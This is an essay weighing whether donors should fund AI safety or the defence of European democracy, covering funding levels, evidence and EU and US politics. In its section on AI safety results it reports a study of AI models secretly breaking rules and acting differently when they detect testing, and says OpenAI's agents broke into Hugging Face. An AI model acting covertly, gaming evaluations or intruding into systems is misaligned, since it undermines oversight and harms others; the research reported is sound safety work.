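Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety and asked the mathematician Timothy Gowers to advise a new institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he agreed because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

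The main philosophical objection is that this way of reasoning can justify almost anything. Nick Bostrom illustrated it in 2009 with a story about a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day and repay him by magic with an enormous number of happy days. Pascal is almost certain the man is lying. But whatever tiny probability he gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Philosophers call this result fanaticism. A donor who accepted it could never pay for a journalist's lawyer, because somebody could always describe a worse catastrophe.

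One way to avoid this problem is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon proposed ignoring probabilities below 1 in 10,000, because he took that to be a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the next day, which such a man ignores. A 2% chance of AI catastrophe is 200 times Buffon's limit, and even FRI's lowest figure, 0.08% by 2030, is eight times the limit. The risk FRI's experts describe is closer to the risks people insure their houses against than to the mugger's promise.

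Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown why any such limit is hard to defend. In their example, a person holds a ticket that guarantees one more year of life. Someone offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten more years, then keeps offering exchanges that each multiply the years by ten and lower the chance by a thousandth of itself. Each exchange looks excellent, but after 10,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 22,000. A person who finds the last ticket absurd has to refuse some exchange along the way, even though it offers ten times as many years at almost the same chance. Every consistent view therefore has some uncomfortable result, and fanaticism is one such result.

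The objection is stronger when applied to the donor's own contribution. In the worked example, the grant for democracy has a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a breakdown, while the equally valuable grant for AI work has about a 1 in 2 million chance of preventing a catastrophe. A donor who wants her money to make a difference has a reason to prefer the democracy grant.

Defenders of expected value reply that voting works the same way. In a country of 84 million, the chance that one vote decides a national election is usually far below one in a million, yet few people who care about democracy would call voting irrational. Thousands of small contributions can together change the result. If every AI safety donor gave nothing because her own donation was too small to matter, nobody would do the work.

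The reply is convincing where small contributions add up. Voters know that each ballot counts once and in the direction they chose. A donor to AI safety can't be as sure, because her money might pay for research that never works, or that helps a company build more dangerous systems sooner. If she cannot tell an effect of 1 in 2 million from an effect of 1 in 2 billion, or from a slightly harmful one, multiplying it by 246 billion hardly helps her decide.

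## Where extra money and work would achieve more

The next €1,000 may do more good if spent on protecting democracy than on reducing AI risk, even if an AI catastrophe would kill far more people than a democratic breakdown. That depends on how much money each field already has and whether anyone knows how to use more money well.

### How crowded each field is

Estimates of funding for European democracy vary widely because they include different things. The EU's main programme for civil society, Citizens, Equality, Rights and Values (CERV), has €1.56 billion for 2021–2027. According to the European Policy Centre's *Securing Europe's civil space* (2025), that is 0.2% of the EU's budget for those years. Part of CERV's money pays for work such as preventing violence against women and town twinning, which may be valuable but does little to stop an autocrat.

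DFRLab (2026), the Atlantic Council's disinformation research group, counted only the money for "democratic resilience" in CERV and in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. It found about €243 million over the same seven years, 84% of it in non-renewable grants and contracts lasting one to three years. An organisation that spends two years training a lawyer in election law may have to let her go when the grant ends. A private donor who can promise five years of support therefore offers something most of this EU money does not.

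National governments add much more. The German programme "Demokratie leben!" ("Live democracy!") has €191 million for 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Fördertheorie und Förderpraxis* (2026). The article also criticises the ministry for trying to influence the content of projects and for an award cycle that makes lasting work difficult.

The only available total for AI safety is less reliable. Longterm Wiki, a largely machine-compiled reference site, puts philanthropic funding at $110–130 million in 2024, or very roughly €110 million.

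| Funding | Per year | Increase from an extra €1 million | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERV | €223 million | 0.4% | National governments, foundations, small donors |
| EU grants for democratic resilience | €35 million | 2.9% | The same, and the rest of CERV |
| "Demokratie leben!" | €191 million | 0.5% | German states and cities, private donors |
| AI safety philanthropy, worldwide | about €110 million | 0.9% | AI companies, governments, most universities |

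By the narrow EU count, democracy is about three times as neglected as AI safety. If the two large public programmes are added together, AI safety is nearly four times as neglected as democracy, and this total still leaves out every other European government. The broader count is fairer for a donor choosing between whole causes, while the narrow one is more useful to someone who has already found a particular kind of work, such as monitoring online election interference, and wants to know whether it is short of money.

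Cuts in American aid have made some democracy work more neglected. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the German Social Democrats, reports that Central and Eastern Europe immediately lost $30–35 million a year for democracy and rights work. That is almost as much as the EU spends each year on democratic resilience, by DFRLab's count. Several important foundations have also cut their funding to Europe, and companies are giving less. A few European governments stepped in, but France, Britain and Germany announced cuts to development and democracy aid, according to Capacity4dev's *European Democracy Support Annual Review 2025*. Transparency International EU's *Urgent call to strengthen and shield European democracy in the upcoming MFF* asks for CERV to receive 0.5% of the next long-term EU budget.

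Even foundations don't have a clear picture of how much they give. *Foundations Working on Democracy in Europe*, an overview by the European philanthropy association Philea, covers a selected sample of 34 organisations from 17 countries. Philea's forum for journalism funders admits that it is hard to persuade new donors that the field needs money when its own members don't know clearly where the money goes. Heinrich and van Gulik (2025) argue in *Scaling up Democracy Funding Across Europe*, an appeal to other foundations, that the survival of Europe's democracies is no longer certain. That may justify more total funding, but a donor still needs to know which parts of the field are short of money.

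The AI safety figure has large gaps too. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from a combined 400 three years earlier. If each of those 1,100 people cost $200,000 a year, an invented but plausible average, the total would be $220 million. Companies and governments must therefore pay for much of the work. The British government put an initial £100 million into what is now its AI Security Institute.

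Many researchers also work on AI safety without belonging to the organisations that specialise in it. In one count of papers on the safety of advanced AI in 2026, specialised organisations or funders supported 150 of 954. Much more money may be coming. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", but did not publish how it would divide the money between the two. One percent of the $25 billion would be about twice the philanthropic total for 2024.

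Even so, few people work on AI safety. A comparable headcount for European democracy depends on whether it includes judges, local reporters and party volunteers, but any of these groups alone is far larger than the AI safety workforce of 1,100. One more full-time specialist added 0.25% to that workforce in 2022 and adds only 0.09% now, so the argument from scarcity weakens as the field grows.

### Can a crowded field still need help?

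In Alene's discussion of democracy and animal welfare, Tobias Häberli applied the three tests to democracy and doubted that it should come first. The figures above support his view that it is one of the least neglected causes. The same comparison applies to AI safety, which, like animal welfare, is a small field next to work on democracy.

His view that only a rise in the danger could justify new priorities is less convincing, because it assumes the old priorities were right. If people underestimated the danger ten years ago, they would have reason to change their priorities even if the danger had not grown since.

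Alene's evidence that the field is crowded is also mostly evidence of public attention. She sees protesters whenever she walks a few blocks from home, and her family and former classmates worry about democracy. But donors usually fund specific tasks, such as a judge's legal defence, and these can go undone even when a field has many supporters.

Another answer, from a commenter called Kes, is that effective altruists who enter a popular field may bring little money of their own but help others spend theirs better. Giving Green, which evaluates climate charities, has directed $56 million, and Kes thinks most of it came from people who already cared about the climate. For democracy, Kes pointed to Power for Democracies, a new charity evaluator in Berlin. Its research director, Samantha Sekar, describes its first major project in *What I Learned Trying to Find the Most Effective Democracy Charities*.

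Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator costs €1 million a year and that its advice guides €20 million that donors would have given to democracy charities anyway. If the recommended charities do 10% more good per euro than the donors' own choices, the gain is worth €2 million of ordinary giving, twice the evaluator's cost. If they do only 3% more, the gain is worth €600,000, which is less than the evaluator costs. A small group can therefore achieve a lot in a crowded field, but only if it can tell good charities from mediocre ones. Sekar says it is still unclear how much structured evaluation improves on donors' existing judgement.

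### A German fund in a hurry

On 10 January 2024 the non-profit newsroom CORRECTIV reported on a secret meeting held the previous November at a hotel near Potsdam. AfD politicians, other far-right activists and wealthy supporters heard a plan there for removing large numbers of people from Germany. Participants later contested parts of the account in court. In the weeks after the report, more than two million people joined demonstrations against the far right, some of the largest in Germany for decades.

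In response to the protests, Effektiv Spenden, a Berlin donation platform associated with effective altruism, opened a "Defending Democracy" fund at once rather than wait for evidence from Power for Democracies, which it had just helped to launch. Power for Democracies was still hiring and did not expect to have reliable recommendations before 2025. At first the fund was only for German organisations. Besides CORRECTIV, it supported groups such as HateAid, which helps victims of online abuse, and the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, which brings court cases over civil liberties.

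Effektiv Spenden called the fund a "beta" version to show that the research behind it was weaker than for its other causes. It also asked existing donors to give to the fund only on top of gifts they had already made or planned. By 30 April 2024 the fund had raised about €287,000. The platform estimated that €21,000 of this, or about 7%, would otherwise have gone to its other causes. That amount is just under 1% of the new donations for all the platform's other grantees. These are the platform's own estimates, but they suggest that few of its donors were choosing between democracy and another cause, and that most of the money came from people who wanted to give to democracy or would not otherwise have given through the platform.

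The fund drew several criticisms on the Effective Altruism Forum. One critic saw a serious conflict of interest. Donors trust Effektiv Spenden to recommend independently checked projects, but the platform was promoting a cause in which it had just helped set up an evaluator, and some people had founded or advised both organisations. The critic wanted the fund moved off the main list of options and these ties clearly stated. Staff who answered objections pointed to the fund's beta label and to text on the website about the weaker evidence and the temporary focus on Germany. Donors could learn from these how uncertain the recommendations were, but they also needed to know who had an interest in the cause, and the critic's remedy would have been easy for the platform to adopt.

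Another critic objected to limiting the fund to Germany, since people can give money abroad even if where they vote or work may depend on where they live. A staff member agreed that Germany was probably not where money could do most for democracy, but said that the early research had concentrated on Germany and that many of the new donors wanted to help there. A colleague hoped to lead these donors to better opportunities later. The critic compared this to "bait and switch" advertising. That seems too harsh, because the website said the fund would probably support work abroad in future.

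A third participant estimated how much the choice of country matters. In early 2024 he gave a 50% chance that someone not committed to democracy would become US president, and at most a 0.5% chance that a party not committed to democracy would enter the next German government. On these figures, the United States was 100 times as urgent. He multiplied this by 4 for its larger population, then divided by 2 and by 10 because American philanthropists have more money and have probably already taken more of the easy opportunities.

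100 × 4 ÷ 2 ÷ 10 = 20

On this estimate, a donation did about 20 times as much good in the United States as in Germany. The result depends heavily on the German chance of 0.5%, which looks too low for the next federal government after the AfD's result in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026. If the chance were 5%, the advantage would fall to a factor of two. In either country, entering government also falls far short of ending democracy.

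More funders were also supporting democracy work in Germany. In May 2024 the alliance Vereint für Demokratie (2024) announced its own fund, backed by businesses and civil society groups, which also gave money to CORRECTIV. PHINEO, a German charity analyst, offers another democracy fund and vets the grantees itself. Effektiv Spenden's staff had warned early on that CORRECTIV, the best-known option, might soon be unable to use more money well because its report had attracted so many donors.

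The Defending Democracy Fund's beta phase ended on 30 July 2025. According to *Major update on our Defending Democracy Fund* (2025), the fund now supports projects worldwide, guided by research from Power for Democracies.

### How Power for Democracies chooses

The evaluator first scored countries on importance, threat, tractability and opportunity, using data from V-Dem, the World Bank and others, and several rounds of expert judgement. It chose Hungary, Turkey, Italy, Indonesia, Poland and Argentina, and treated the United States as a separate case.

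At the same time, researchers quickly reviewed the literature on about 35 tactics, from investigative journalism to voter mobilisation. They scored each one on the quality of the experiments, whether a sound theory explained why it should work, and whether it suited the context. For each priority country, they interviewed about five experts and worked out how a promising tactic might counter a particular threat. Two researchers then independently scored the organisations using that tactic and spoke to their previous funders. Finally, senior colleagues reviewed the organisations that passed. The process took nine months.

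The first recommendations appeared in November 2025 and covered Turkey, Argentina and the United States. In Turkey and Argentina, the evaluator chose organisations that provide legal support or bring strategic lawsuits (cases intended to change the law or its enforcement for many people). One of them, the Media and Law Studies Association in Turkey, defends roughly 150 journalists a year, according to The School for Moral Ambition's *You’ve Heard of the Authoritarian Playbook. It’s Time We Got Our Own*.

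The American choice, Freedom2Vote, works to raise turnout. A reader on the forum asked how that would counter authoritarianism, since people who rarely vote have been among Donald Trump's strongest supporters. Higher turnout can be good for a democracy whoever wins, but the reader is right that it isn't the same as resisting an authoritarian candidate, so a donor who wants to do that can't assume that giving to Freedom2Vote will help.

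The evaluator makes no recommendations for Germany, apparently because its method gives priority to countries under greater threat and German democracy still looks stable next to the others on its list. Evelyn H. and others would choose differently, because they want to defend a democracy when they think protecting it is easiest, which is while it is still stable and scores low on threat.

The evaluator in effect paused its work in Hungary when a proposed law threatened to restrict foreign money for civil society. Less than a year after the law was proposed, Hungarians voted Viktor Orbán out. The pause was sensible, since a grant is no use to an organisation that cannot legally receive it, but it left the evaluator with no recommendation for the most important European election of the period. Sekar accepts that her organisation cannot send money overnight when police raid a journalist's home,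 but she argues that a list of checked organisations lets emergency donors act faster. That is plausible wherever the list covers the country concerned.

The School for Moral Ambition, a non-profit co-founded by Rutger Bregman, pays professionals to work for under-resourced organisations. It tried to build a similar comparison for Europe by itself, but after five months its student researchers had produced about a tenth of what it needed to launch a programme. It now works with Power for Democracies and plans to place its first democracy fellows in September 2027, after the French presidential election. The programme may suit people who want to contribute work rather than money, but it starts too late for anyone who thinks the next year is decisive.

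### What studies of democracy work have found

The School's researchers found little evidence about costs. The American aid agency USAID commissioned a map of about 1,500 studies, most of which focused on civic education and voter information. Fewer than 15% included any data on cost. Without that data, donors cannot work out how much a euro will achieve, even when an effect is proven.

Some of the best experiments concern election fraud. *Democracy Promotion as an EA Cause Area*, a 2020 essay, cites two. In one, the political scientist Susan Hyde studied Armenia's 2003 presidential election, where international observers were assigned to polling stations almost at random. President Robert Kocharyan won about 54% of the first-round vote at stations without observers and about 48% at stations with them. Since the two groups of stations were otherwise similar, the most likely explanation is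 that observers prevented some of the cheating.

Michael Callen and James Long ran an experiment during Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election. Some polling centres posted their results publicly, but officials could change the numbers before they reached the national count. The researchers chose about half of 471 centres at random and sent their managers a letter saying that someone would photograph the posted results and compare them with the official ones. At these centres, theft of election materials fell by about 60%, and votes for candidates connected to election officials fell by about 25%.

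These modest measures had large effects, but they address a problem that most EU countries do not have. International observers judged that Hungary administered its 2022 election well but that the contest was unfair because of biased media and the mixing of state and party. Photographing the results would not have made the media less biased or separated the party from the state.

The 2020 essay also cites research on aid that is conditional on reform. Allison Carnegie and Nikolay Marinov used the rotating presidency of the EU's Council as a natural experiment. When a former colonial power held the presidency while officials planned the budget, its former colonies received more EU aid for reasons unrelated to their own politics. The extra aid improved human rights and democracy, but only briefly. A government or the EU can attach such conditions to its money, but a private donor has far too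 little money to influence a finance ministry.

The evidence is less exact for the methods a European donor can fund. Power for Democracies found reasonable evidence for nonviolent resistance, strategic lawsuits and campaigns for legal reform, and weaker evidence for training journalists and involving citizens directly in decisions. A lawsuit worked in Poland, probably because the court acted quickly. In 2018 the government lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges and forced many of them out. The European Commission sued, and in October the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the change while the case continued. The judges returned to work, and parliament reversed the law within weeks. Hungary's judges had won a similar case six years earlier, but only after others had taken many of their posts. However, the Commission brought the Polish case, and a charity's lawsuit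 might not have moved as fast.

The effect of the protests that followed CORRECTIV's report is harder to assess. The AfD had been above 20% in national polls and won 15.9% in the European election in June 2024. But a new party led by Sahra Wagenknecht was competing for some of the same voters, and scandals had damaged the AfD's leading candidate. The report brought a huge number of people onto the streets, which is an achievement for a small newsroom, but any effect on the AfD's vote seems to have faded by February 2025, when the party won 20.8% in the federal election.

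### What AI safety can show for its money

AI safety researchers can run cleaner experiments because they can test the same system before and after a change. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. After the training, the model o3 acted covertly in 0.4% of test cases, down from 13%.

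The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert behaviour less likely. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following July. This does not prove that the training failed, since OpenAI may have trained the later system differently, but it shows that a thirtyfold improvement on a test did not make the company's systems safe in general.

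Such a result also lowers the risk of catastrophe only if the company adopts the method, other companies copy it, and the method keeps working on more capable systems. Defending democracy involves similar steps, since a journalist's acquittal has to help keep the press free, and a free press has to help keep elections fair. But defenders of democracy can at least study past breakdowns to see which steps usually fail, whereas AI safety researchers have no past catastrophe to study.

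Other measures of AI safety work count the people who join the field. Longterm Wiki reports that 37% of the participants in a 2022 course by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, went on to work in the field full-time, and that training programmes cost between $5,000 and $40,000 for each person who changes career. At those prices, $1 million would bring 25 to 200 new people into a field of 1,100. But the prices exclude the recruits' future salaries, and some recruits would have joined anyway. These figures also measure only how many people join. If the field already has too few experienced people to supervise its junior researchers, new recruits will achieve less than earlier ones did.

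*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which finances much AI safety work, had more good applicants in 2025 than it could support. Zvi advised the fund in both 2021 and 2025, and in 2021 he struggled to find worthy applicants. He wants the field to grow, so his standard may be generous, but the change is still informative because he judged both rounds.

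A donor without specialist knowledge can give through a fund. Giving What We Can, which checks charity evaluators, considers the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund reliable (*2025 charity recommendations are in just in time for giving tuesday*, 2025). Both support work on AI risk. Such checks can show how carefully a fund selects its grants, but not whether those grants prevented a catastrophe.

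No one in either field can say how much a given sum lowers the risk. AI work could match democracy work in expected years of life saved with a much smaller effect on risk, but democracy work more often produces visible results. Donors have a good case for funding AI safety if they think its methods have even a modest chance of carrying over to future systems. If they doubt that, they can find more solid evidence for legal defence, although this evidence shows that it helps particular people and institutions, and only indirectly that it makes democratic breakdown less likely.

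### Who has influence, and where

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks that stopping the Trump administration would now do more good than anything else for AI safety, animals and the climate. He does not work on it himself because he lives far from the United States, in a country where fascism is not a major force, and has no particular way to affect the outcome. Since so many people already oppose Trump, he expects to do more good elsewhere. But he advises people with real influence to work on it, such as those in the AI industry who could persuade companies to stop giving Trump money before the American elections in November 2026.

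The reasoning is sound. It separates how important a problem is from whether a particular person should work on it, two questions that people often merge. Even the most important problem in the world is a poor choice for someone who cannot affect it. But his conclusion needs some adjustment for most Europeans. A teacher in Magdeburg, the capital of Saxony-Anhalt, lives where the far right came close to a majority. If she joins a local group with five active members, she increases its workforce by a fifth, however many people are active across Germany. She might make hardly any difference in a large party in Berlin.

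An official in the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the AI Act, may have more influence over American AI companies than most Americans do. A law graduate in Brussels who could work on either elections or AI rules should compare the two jobs, including who would get each one if she turned it down. If the election monitor has 200 qualified applicants and the AI organisation has three, including her, her choice matters more at the AI organisation, unless the other two are as good as she is.

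Donations depend less on location, as the critic of Effektiv Spenden's fund pointed out, but laws still restrict them. Foreigners may not donate to American election campaigns, and the platform recommends only organisations that qualify for tax relief in the countries where it operates. The donor in Vienna can pay for a Turkish journalist's lawyer or AI safety research in London as easily as for a project at home, but her vote counts only in Austria, where the far-right Freedom Party came first in 2024.

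## Whether work on one threat helps or hinders work on the other

Money spent on one cause can't be spent on the other, but work on either can still affect the other. Warnings about AI might take attention away from the far right. An authoritarian government might undo a country's AI rules. An AI safety group that campaigns against such a government might lose the support of politicians whose votes it needs.

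### Whether worry runs out

Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms assume that people have a limited amount of concern. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists from the University of Zurich, tested that assumption in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

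In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, one group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

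The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change | Statistically significant after correction? |
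|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Capability (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. With that many tests at the usual 5% level, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The one sign of distraction, in the second experiment, narrowly missed the stricter threshold and was not reproduced in the larger third experiment. Gilardi concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the public debate should not be "either-or".

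This is good evidence against the simplest version of the accusation, but it is of little help in the choice between AI and the far right, because the published findings compare one kind of AI harm with another. Someone could read about extinction, worry more about every kind of AI harm, and give less thought to the AfD. The participants also gave their ratings soon after reading a few headlines, which is very different from years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the effect on institutions, including their funding, expertise and regulatory attention, as an open question.

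### Money and official attention

An analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum looked for effects on institutions in late 2023, a few months after the risk of extinction from AI first became a major news story. Its author worked in AI governance and felt closer to people worried about extinction, but admitted that each strand of evidence was weak.

The author found little sign that concern about extinction from AI displaced attention to its present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Critics of present harms gained Twitter followers faster than before. In a statistical model of Google searches, interest in extinction was associated with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. The model found no clear effect for most topics.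 It also assumed that no hidden factor drove both kinds of search, an assumption that is unlikely to hold.

In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so the second grant may reflect decisions made before the headlines. The clearest evidence the other way is the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects closely related to extinction. The organisers said existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms.

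Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, has since said that he was wrong to worry about distraction, both in public opinion and in the coalitions that lobby for new laws. He thinks campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since 2023, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

None of this measures how much the defence of democracy loses to work on AI. The nearest figure comes from Effektiv Spenden, which estimates that €100 given to its democracy fund takes about €7 from everything else the platform recommends, and only part of that from AI safety. But those donors were moved by mass protests, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget has to take the whole €100 from other uses.

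Competition for politicians' time is probably stronger. The European Parliament's civil liberties committee has handled the rule of law in Hungary and was also one of the two committees in charge of the AI Act, so its members have less time for one issue when they work on the other.

Warnings about extinction may also interest the public too little to draw much attention away from other issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that campaign on AI, recommend building support for regulation by appealing to everyday worries. That may work, but far-right parties also seek the support of voters who fear for their jobs, so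 an AI campaign of this kind would compete with them for the same voters.

### What European surveys ask

The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) covers both dangers in one survey. In November 2025, pollsters surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 11 countries, including Germany, France, Italy and Britain, on 32 risks. They asked how great a risk each one posed to the respondent's country, how soon it might happen, how much damage it would do, whether it was growing and how well prepared the country was. Each answer counts for a fifth of the score.

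In the combined ranking for the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies, "autonomous robots/artificial intelligence" rose 12 places between 2021 and 2025, and "breakdown of democracy in my country" rose five. An item can rise only if another falls, and those that fell included a future pandemic, by 18 places, and climate change, by five. Fear for democracy therefore did not drop in the ranking as fear of AI rose, though other events could have raised both.

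Neither danger is the top concern in any of the three largest EU countries. Germans worry most about cyberattacks, the French about radical Islamic terrorism, and Italians about extreme weather and forest fires. Americans worry most about political polarisation, and 60% of them think that within five years democracy could break down or be at major risk of doing so.

The wording is ambiguous. An AfD voter who expects the courts to ban her party may rate the breakdown of democracy as a very serious risk, and so may a Social Democrat who fears the AfD. Respondents who worry about "artificial intelligence" may be thinking of losing a job or of the end of humanity. The answers show that people worry about both subjects, but not how many of them fear fascism or an AI catastrophe.

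The EU's Eurobarometer surveys mostly treat AI as a source of false information. Hess (2026) reports that wars and disinformation were top concerns in a Eurobarometer survey for the European Parliament. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) puts concern at 72% for wars near the EU's borders and 69% for disinformation. The European Parliament's *Irish optimism shines despite global challenges in new EU survey* reports that 76% of Irish respondents worry about disinformation and 75% about fake content made by AI, so they seem to see the two as nearly the same problem.

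In another Eurobarometer, on threats to democracy, more than 40% of respondents chose foreign manipulation and disinformation, with a higher share in Sweden. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) reports experts' warning that the wording and media coverage may have influenced the answers. In June 2026, pollsters interviewed 25,904 people for Eurobarometer's *EU challenges and priorities* (2026). The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reports that 38% wanted clear labels on AI-generated or manipulated content. Such labels might make elections fairer, but they would not help keep a very capable AI system under control.

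### Who writes Europe's AI rules

The history of the EU's AI Act only partly supports the idea that authoritarian and far-right politicians are the main opponents of AI regulation. People who see democracy as a precondition for AI safety might expect them to be. The European Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Christian Democrats, Social Democrats, Liberals and Greens had about 490 seats between them, so at least 30 of the votes in favour came from the nationalist right, the radical left or members without a group. Some opponents had democratic reasons, such as Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens and objected that the Act allowed too much facial recognition.

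All 27 governments, including Viktor Orbán's, had endorsed the text the month before. The strongest resistance to binding rules for the most capable models had come in November 2023 from France, Germany and Italy, which wanted codes of conduct instead. Of the three, only Italy had a far-right head of government.

That government later passed its own AI law. In September 2025 the Italian parliament, where Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy is the largest party, approved prison terms of one to five years for spreading harmful deepfakes. AfD politicians, by contrast, attack the AI Act as overregulation from Brussels. They object mainly to rules made by the EU, and that objection would apply to almost any European law on AI, whatever risk the law addressed.

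Mainstream parties also led the effort to delay parts of the Act. On 18 November 2025 France and Germany called for a one-year postponement of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The next day the European Commission, whose president is a Christian Democrat, proposed a longer delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The three groups to the right of the Christian Democrats have only about 190 seats, so at least 370 of the votes in favour came from other members.

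The final law postpones many duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The postponed duties cover software that helps decide who gets a job, a welfare benefit or a visa, and several uses of AI by police. The rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, stay in place. Europe's mainstream parties have therefore delayed protections against the automated administration that Rainer Mühlhoff fears, while keeping the part of the Act that deals most directly with catastrophe.

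### What an authoritarian turn would change

A stronger far right could still weaken AI policy without writing any of it. The Christian Democrats and the groups to their right now have a majority in the European Parliament, so the Christian Democrats no longer need to compromise with the left on every vote. In November 2025 they used this majority to cut back companies' duties on the environment and human rights, over the objections of most of the centre-left. They could cut back the AI Act in the same way.

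In the Council, where member states vote, four governments can usually block a law if their countries have more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Italy, Poland and Czechia together have about 39%. If nationalists governed all four, they could stop new AI rules that the rest of the EU wanted. But other governments could block a repeal in the same way, so nationalists would find it easier to stop new rules than to repeal existing ones.

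Enforcement depends more directly on the state of democracy. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned most live facial recognition by police in public places. Civil rights groups argued that Hungary's law on facial recognition at Pride marches broke the Act. Whether it did depended partly on whether the system worked quickly enough to count as live. National authorities enforce the ban, so a government that has captured its regulators can ignore it until the Commission or a court steps in.

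The Commission's AI Office, however, supervises the most capable models, so an autocrat in one small member state could do little to exempt an American company from the office's checks. The precondition argument is therefore strong for the use of AI against a country's own citizens, but weaker for loss of control as long as the EU's institutions stay independent.

AI rules can also strengthen an autocrat. To limit dangerous AI, a state has to know who is training very large systems and be able to stop them, and a government could use those powers against its critics. Releasing powerful models openly makes a monopoly harder, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is released. Regulating only models above a high threshold can reduce this conflict. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk only if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which affects a small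 number of developers and leaves newspapers, campaign groups and most universities alone. Independent courts would still need to check how the state used its powers.

### Pressure from Washington

Most leading AI companies are American, so a change of government in the United States can matter more for AI risk than one in Europe. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This was a loss both for people who feared extinction and for people who feared biased software.

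In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Three days later, he gave a speech in Munich about Europe's firewalls against the far right. That same week, the European Commission announced it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. The Commission denied acting under American pressure, and European companies had also been lobbying against the proposal, so the timing is only weak evidence that American pressure caused the withdrawal.

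The US government later took more direct measures. In December 2025 it welcomed the growing influence of "patriotic European parties" in its National Security Strategy. That month, the State Department also barred five Europeans from the country and accused them of censoring Americans. The five included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had helped write the EU's rules for online platforms, and the two directors of HateAid, the German group that Effektiv Spenden's democracy fund had supported.

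The dispute was mostly about online speech, and the parts of European law that concern catastrophic AI risk attracted less anger. When the EU asked AI companies to sign a voluntary code of practice in 2025, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and rejected those on transparency and copyright. Musk supports the AfD, so someone can be hostile to the defenders of European democracy and still accept some AI safety rules. But a European government that depends on the United States for its defence may find it hard to enforce any technology law against American companies. Work that helps Europe resist such pressure would protect both its elections and its AI rules.

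### Can anti-fascist work be non-partisan?

Organisations that work on AI risk need access to whoever governs, which gives them a reason to stay out of party politics. This caution may extend to discussion of democracy itself. In a dispute about the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2026 conference in San Francisco, the organiser of an unofficial event on democracy claims that the centre barred the subject and cited its tax-exempt status. American charities may not campaign for or against candidates, but they may discuss policy, so the law would allow a lecture on how governments capture courts.

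The organiser blames the policy on fear of the Trump administration, called the centre cowardly and complained that it was not open about its reasons. The organiser also reports that an employee who had not set the policy thought it was more likely due to haste than strategy. Another commenter considered giving a false explanation a serious breach of the movement's norms. The centre does not appear to have published its own version, so the organiser is the only source for the claim.

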